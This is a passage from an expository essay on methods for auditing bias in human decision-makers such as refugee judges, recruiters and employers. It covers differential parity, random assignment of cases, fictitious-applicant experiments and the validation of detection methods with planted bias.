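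The method also assumes that every decision-maker, and the panel, receives cases from the same pool. That may not be true of Canadian refugee judges, if Barale and colleagues are right that the board doesn't assign cases at random. If a judge hears mostly Haitian claims, a model has little evidence of how that judge would treat Nigerian ones. A panel rereading the files also couldn't watch the claimants testify, so it might disagree with a judge for a good reason.

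### Comparing one set of decisions with another

Yu, Xi and Shetty (2026), in *Differential Parity*, avoid the question of who is right. They ask only whether one decision-maker favours a group more than another decision-maker does. If R₀(x) and R₁(x) are two people's ratings of case x, and A(x) is the group of the person concerned, differential parity is the condition that

R₀(x) − R₁(x) is independent of A(x)

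For example, one recruiter might rate women one point higher than a colleague does and men two points lower. The recruiter then favours women by three points relative to the colleague, and the colleague favours men by three points relative to the recruiter. A difference counts as a relative bias if it is statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations.

Two recruiters often rate different cases, so Yu and colleagues compare each recruiter's ratings with a model's. They train the model on one recruiter's ratings and calculate its average error for each recruiter and each group. Suppose the model rates women 0.2 points higher than recruiter 0 does, and 0.7 points higher than recruiter 1 does. They would then estimate that recruiter 0 rates women 0.5 points higher than recruiter 1 does. If the model tends to rate women too high, that error is in both comparisons, and the subtraction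 removes it. This works only if the two recruiters' cases are similar enough for the model to make the same average error on both.

The researchers tested the bridge on 5,500 photographs of faces. Each of 60 people had rated every photograph for beauty from 1 to 5, so the true differences between raters were known. They compared three of the raters and the average of all 60, but in each comparison the method received one side's ratings for half of the photographs and the other side's ratings for the other half.

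| Method | Real differences missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictions compared directly with the other rater | 9% | 15.5% |
| Bridge that subtracts the model's errors | 7.5% | 9.5% in the paper's summary, but 4.3% from its detailed results |
| Comparing each rater's average gap between groups | 64% | 0% |

Some comparisons are between a rater and themselves, which makes them a good placebo test because the true difference is zero. For one rater, the direct comparison wrongly found a relative bias between the sexes in 6 of 20 random splits, and the bridge did so in 2. Many of the bridge's other false alarms were real differences slightly below the 0.2 threshold, so they were less serious errors.

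#### Who is biased relative to whom

Yu and colleagues also applied the method to 148 applicants to a PhD programme in 2022. Five committee members rated each applicant separately, then met to agree on a joint rating. Member 4 favoured applicants with a US degree less than the committee did in its joint ratings, by 0.52 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues suggest warning this member about the bias.

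The same results could also mean that the discussion moved the committee towards member 1's view. Member 1 favoured applicants with a US degree more than each of the other four members did, by 0.33 to 0.56 standard deviations, but did not differ significantly from the joint rating. If the discussion did have that effect, the warning would go to the member who disagreed most with member 1, the committee's most unusual rater. Differential parity can't show which of the two was fair, as the researchers acknowledge.

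It also can't detect a bias that both decision-makers share. If two recruiters each rate women a point too low, the difference between their biases is zero.

A less obvious problem arises when one decision-maker is more lenient. In an invented court, Judge Crane grants strong and middling claims, and Judge Doyle grants only strong ones. Neither considers sex. Among 100 men and 100 women, 20 of each have strong claims, but 20 men and 40 women have middling ones. Crane would grant 40 men's claims and 60 women's, while Doyle would grant 20 of each. The gap between their grant rates is 20 points for men and 40 points for women, so the test would show that Crane favours women relative to Doyle. This is correct as a description, but both judges apply the same standard to men and women.

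### Judges who receive cases at random

A 2010 study by Price and Wolfers found that white basketball referees called relatively more fouls on Black players than Black referees did. Yu and colleagues object that the referees worked on different games, so Black players might have happened to commit more fouls when the referee was white. The objection is much weaker if a league assigns referees to games at random, because only chance could then create such a pattern. A significance test measures how often chance would do so.

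Courts sometimes assign cases in a similar way. In the example of Judges Ames and Burke, their grant rates might have differed because Burke heard more of the strong claims. If the court had assigned the cases by lot, that explanation would be practically impossible, and the judges would have to have different standards.

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, is the best-known study of real asylum judges. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. US immigration courts generally distribute cases without regard to their merits, so differences in the strength of the claims are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Nationally, female judges granted 54% of claims and male judges 37%. That comparison is harder to interpret, because male and female judges may also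 have had different careers or worked in different courts.

Random assignment also provides a good test of detection methods. If judges receive equivalent cases, adjusting for the mix of cases should hardly change the gaps between the judges. If two judges differ by 20 points and adjustment shrinks the gap to 5, the method has probably adjusted for something the judges influenced, such as remarks about credibility in their written reasons. This check isn't available in the Canadian archive, but researchers could first try a method on a court with random assignment.

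#### What random assignment leaves out

The judge in Miami who granted 5% of Colombian claims may have been equally strict with everyone, so a gap between judges doesn't establish bias against a group. To study bias against women, an auditor would have to compare each judge's grant rates for men and women. Suppose one judge grants 40% of claims from both men and women, while another grants 40% of men's claims and 25% of women's. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the women before the second judge had weaker claims than the women before the first. But women's claims might be weaker on average across the court, so the comparison can't show whether the second judge is biased against women or the first is biased in their favour.

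The method measures disagreement between judges, so it cannot detect a prejudice they all share. If every judge demanded the same extra evidence from women, for example, all of them would show the same gap, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. The method also covers only people whose cases reach a judge.

Cases are usually assigned to judges at random only within one court and period, so differences between cities can still reflect different cases. Some courts also send certain cases, such as those of detained people, to particular judges. An auditor can check for this by comparing judges' cases on facts recorded before assignment, such as nationality and age. If these differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment wasn't random.

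### Applications that differ only in a name

Experiments with fictitious applicants can detect a bias that all decision-makers share, because the researcher assigns each applicant's group at random. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted around a quarter of the applicants with distinctively white names. Distinctively Black names reduced that rate by 2.1 percentage points, or about 8%.

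Companies varied widely around the average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Even after limiting the false discovery rate to 5%, the researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants.

On average, the companies in their study contacted men and women about equally often, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Some favoured men and others favoured women, and these gaps roughly cancelled out. A detection method that found no gender gap in the pooled data for a whole industry would be right about the average but would miss the bias at individual companies.

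These results could serve as a partial answer key. If the companies opened their hiring records, researchers could check whether a detection method ranks the most discriminatory ones near the top. A method could disagree with the experiment about a particular company and still be right, because the experiment has error too. Each company received about 770 applications on average. If a quarter led to a contact and the replies were independent, the standard error of one company's racial gap would be about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap. Sending several applications to the same vacancy reduces this error.

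Fictitious applications measure only an employer's first response. An employer who contacts everyone equally may still discriminate in interviews, pay or promotion. Since the fictitious applicants have equivalent qualifications, the experiment also can't detect an unnecessary requirement that excludes more people from one group. If the Duke Power Company had received such applications from Black and white candidates who all had diplomas, it could have treated them identically while its diploma rule excluded most Black workers.

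Judges and welfare offices are harder to test, because a false refugee claim or benefit application would usually be illegal and would take time away from real applicants. Researchers can ask judges to decide written hypothetical cases, but judges who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual.

### Is planted bias too easy to find?

Experiments and random assignment involve real decisions, but they are unavailable in most places where auditors work. Planted bias is available everywhere, which is why much of the evidence about detection methods comes from it. The main objection is that planted bias is simpler than real bias. A computer can flip 20% of one group's labels at random, whereas a real official might doubt only certain women, on certain kinds of evidence, and record the evidence in a way that supports the doubt.

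Planting bias can also favour methods that make the same assumptions. Legast and colleagues chose their data because male and female students had nearly equal pass rates, and treated those results as fair. When they lower only the male students' scores, almost all of the gap in the labels is bias, so a test of demographic parity on complete records will look excellent. The same test could be badly wrong in refugee decisions, where some groups may have stronger claims than others. The researchers recognise that their data similarly favoured removing bias by withholding the protected attribute from the model. This did well because results were almost unrelated to gender in the original data, and they expect it to do worse if other features reveal the group.

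One reply is that researchers can test their method under unfavourable conditions, which makes its success more convincing. Dong and colleagues gave men and women the same share of correct positive answers, which favours comparing selection rates, but their method was still more accurate. They also generated the correct answers with one type of model and estimated the bias with another, which broke the assumption behind their proof. In simulations of the robust outcome test, Gaebler and Goel used risk distributions that only roughly met the conditions of their theorem.

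A method's failure to detect a planted bias is also informative, even if the bias is crude. When researchers flipped every favourable label for Black defendants in the COMPAS data, the equal opportunity gap barely changed. The same gap is therefore unlikely to be a reliable way to detect a subtler bias in similar data.

The size of the planted bias also matters. The smallest nonzero share of labels that Ceccon and colleagues flipped was 20%. Black applicants lost about 8% of contacts in the large hiring experiment and a third in the older one by Bertrand and Mullainathan, where white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. So 20% is within the range that experiments have found, but a method that detects it might miss the bias of a typical large employer today. Researchers could plant 5% or 10% and report how often each method finds it, and how often each method reports bias when they have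 planted none.

None of this solves the problem of unrecorded information. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the decisions depend on columns in the dataset and some random noise, so a model can learn most of what drives them. A judge may react to a claimant's accent or hesitation, which may appear in the file only as a lack of credibility. Researchers can imitate this by using a column to plant the bias and then hiding that column from the method, but they have to guess how strongly the hidden information influences real judges.
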